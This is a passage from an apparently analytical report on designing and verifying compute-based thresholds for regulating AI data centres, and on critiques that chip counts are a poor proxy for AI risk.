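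A threshold can be based on installed or operational capacity. An inspector can count installed chips even when the power is off, and an operator can't get below the limit by unplugging a few racks, but the count includes chips that can't yet be used. Operational capacity is closer to what the law is meant to regulate, but it is harder to prove and can fall again, as it did when winter weather took buildings at Abilene offline. An operator could also stay below the limit by delaying connection of the last few racks. For a duty to report, installed capacity seems the better choice, since reporting a cluster a month early does little harm.

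**Rated or measured power.** For limits in megawatts, rated power is easy to calculate from a chip count and doesn't change with the workload, but it can be too high. Meta's 1,200-watt chips ran with a cap of 1,020 watts, so their rating overstated their maximum draw by 18%. Measured power would include undeclared equipment, but an operator could stay under the limit by never running all its chips at once. A rule could use rated power for the limit and require meter readings as a check.

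**Site or company totals.** One inspector can verify a site total, but using site totals gives a company a reason to build two sites with 15,000 chips each instead of one with 30,000. A company total prevents this but requires a list of every site and a rule for counting rented computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes products in which another company runs a developer's models. Anthropic pays for the computing in such arrangements, while OpenAI did not before 2026. Assigning the computing to one company rather than the other may change a developer's estimated total by 10–25%. Near a limit of 20,000 chips, the difference is 2,000 to 5,000 chips, or up to two weeks of growth at the invented site.

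**A fixed date or a duty for each phase.** Reports on fixed dates are easy to compare and give inspectors a definite list to check. But the invented site could add 30,000 chips between quarterly reports. The six-month look-ahead in the Commerce Department's proposal would have addressed this. If day 0 were 1 January, the site would cross the limit in early March, six weeks before the 15 April report, but the company should already have reported its plans on 15 January. After reporting a cluster, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for each of the next seven quarters, so regulators wouldn't have had to guess whether a missing report meant no change.

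A duty to report each new phase would give more current information and wouldn't rely on plans, which often change. The law would need to define a phase, because otherwise an operator could call eight buildings one phase and report only when the last was finished. Quarterly reports plus a notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold would avoid most of these problems.

A verifier can set a safety margin below the limit, which the OIML guide calls a guard band. If the verifier clears only sites with estimates below 14,300 chips, each cleared site has at most a 10% chance of being over 20,000, on the same bell-curve assumption. The margin burdens operators who obey the law. At a site that is growing quickly, the duty merely starts 17 days early, but a company that stops at 15,000 chips would be under suspicion permanently. Companies that know the limit may well build to just below it,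 which would make doubtful cases more common.

A margin is easier to defend if the only consequence of crossing it is that the operator must supply an inventory. Food inspectors use a similar method for the steroid nandrolone, which occurs naturally in some animals. In the OIML guide's example, the legal threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre. If a quick test shows 2.37 or more, the sample is suspect and a laboratory runs a confirmation test. The cutoff is above the legal threshold because the example requires a 95% chance of a violation before calling a sample suspect. A regulator more worried about missing clusters would set the cutoff below the legal threshold.

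### Whether capacity is a guide to risk

Some critics think that even a perfect count would measure the wrong thing. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that models now gain much of their ability after training, by reasoning for longer, trying a problem many times, or using tools and memory, none of which adds to the training total. He gives a hypothetical example of an ability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that does more work on each answer. If those figures are right, the 50,000-chip site could do the training in under six hours instead of 23 days.

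Training is also becoming more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year from now. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it originally, and copying abilities from a stronger model can keep a developer below a threshold.

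Chip counts also understate growth in what the chips can do for users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that a single numerical threshold misses harmful systems that need little computing and catches large ones that have nothing to do with weapons. The paper also argues that thresholds draw attention to whatever inspectors can measure and away from who is using a system and why. Much of the capacity at a large site may be used to answer ordinary requests.

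Lowering the limits wouldn't necessarily help. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computing power needed for harmful campaigns with the amount needed for typical academic and business work. The computing power used in a single academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A limit low enough to prevent this would also stop a lot of legitimate research.

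Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points but reply that a threshold is only meant to select whom to examine. Ansari himself considers training thresholds a useful first screen, necessary but not sufficient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls inputs such as computing power "only a proxy" for abilities, and suggests that a regulator could use several thresholds, any one of which would bring a system into scope. A narrow but dangerous model could then qualify because of its abilities.

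Thresholds can select only a small group of companies. Mondaq reports that the government expected no more than 15 to exceed the thresholds in the 2024 Commerce proposal. Those companies would have had to answer questions about safety tests and security. If one of them turned out to be using its chips only to serve customers, including it would have meant some unnecessary paperwork.

Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support them if governments design them well, some would avoid them, and some would use them only alongside measures that track risk more closely. It describes a trade-off between reliable measures that may be poor proxies for risk, such as training compute, and measures that reflect risk better but are hard to obtain, such as how people use a model after release.

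The reply is convincing for rules that lead to questions, but much less so for rules that ban something. A ban relies on the number alone, so any weakness of the proxy becomes a weakness of the law. The reply also doesn't address dangerous systems that never reach the threshold, because closer examination of the selected companies won't find them. Baker and colleagues accept that cautious thresholds may be necessary where precise rules are impossible, but want governments to reassess them periodically.

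Lower limits would make verification harder. The present limit is 20,000 B200s, which need about 42 MW of IT power. Satellites can reliably detect sites only down to about 10 MW, or roughly 4,800 B200s. If governments lowered the limit as fast as training became more efficient, it would fall below that level in about four to sixteen months, depending on the estimate of efficiency gains. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. They expect monitoring at declared sites to become more expensive but remain workable, because inspectors can still deal with each chip individually.
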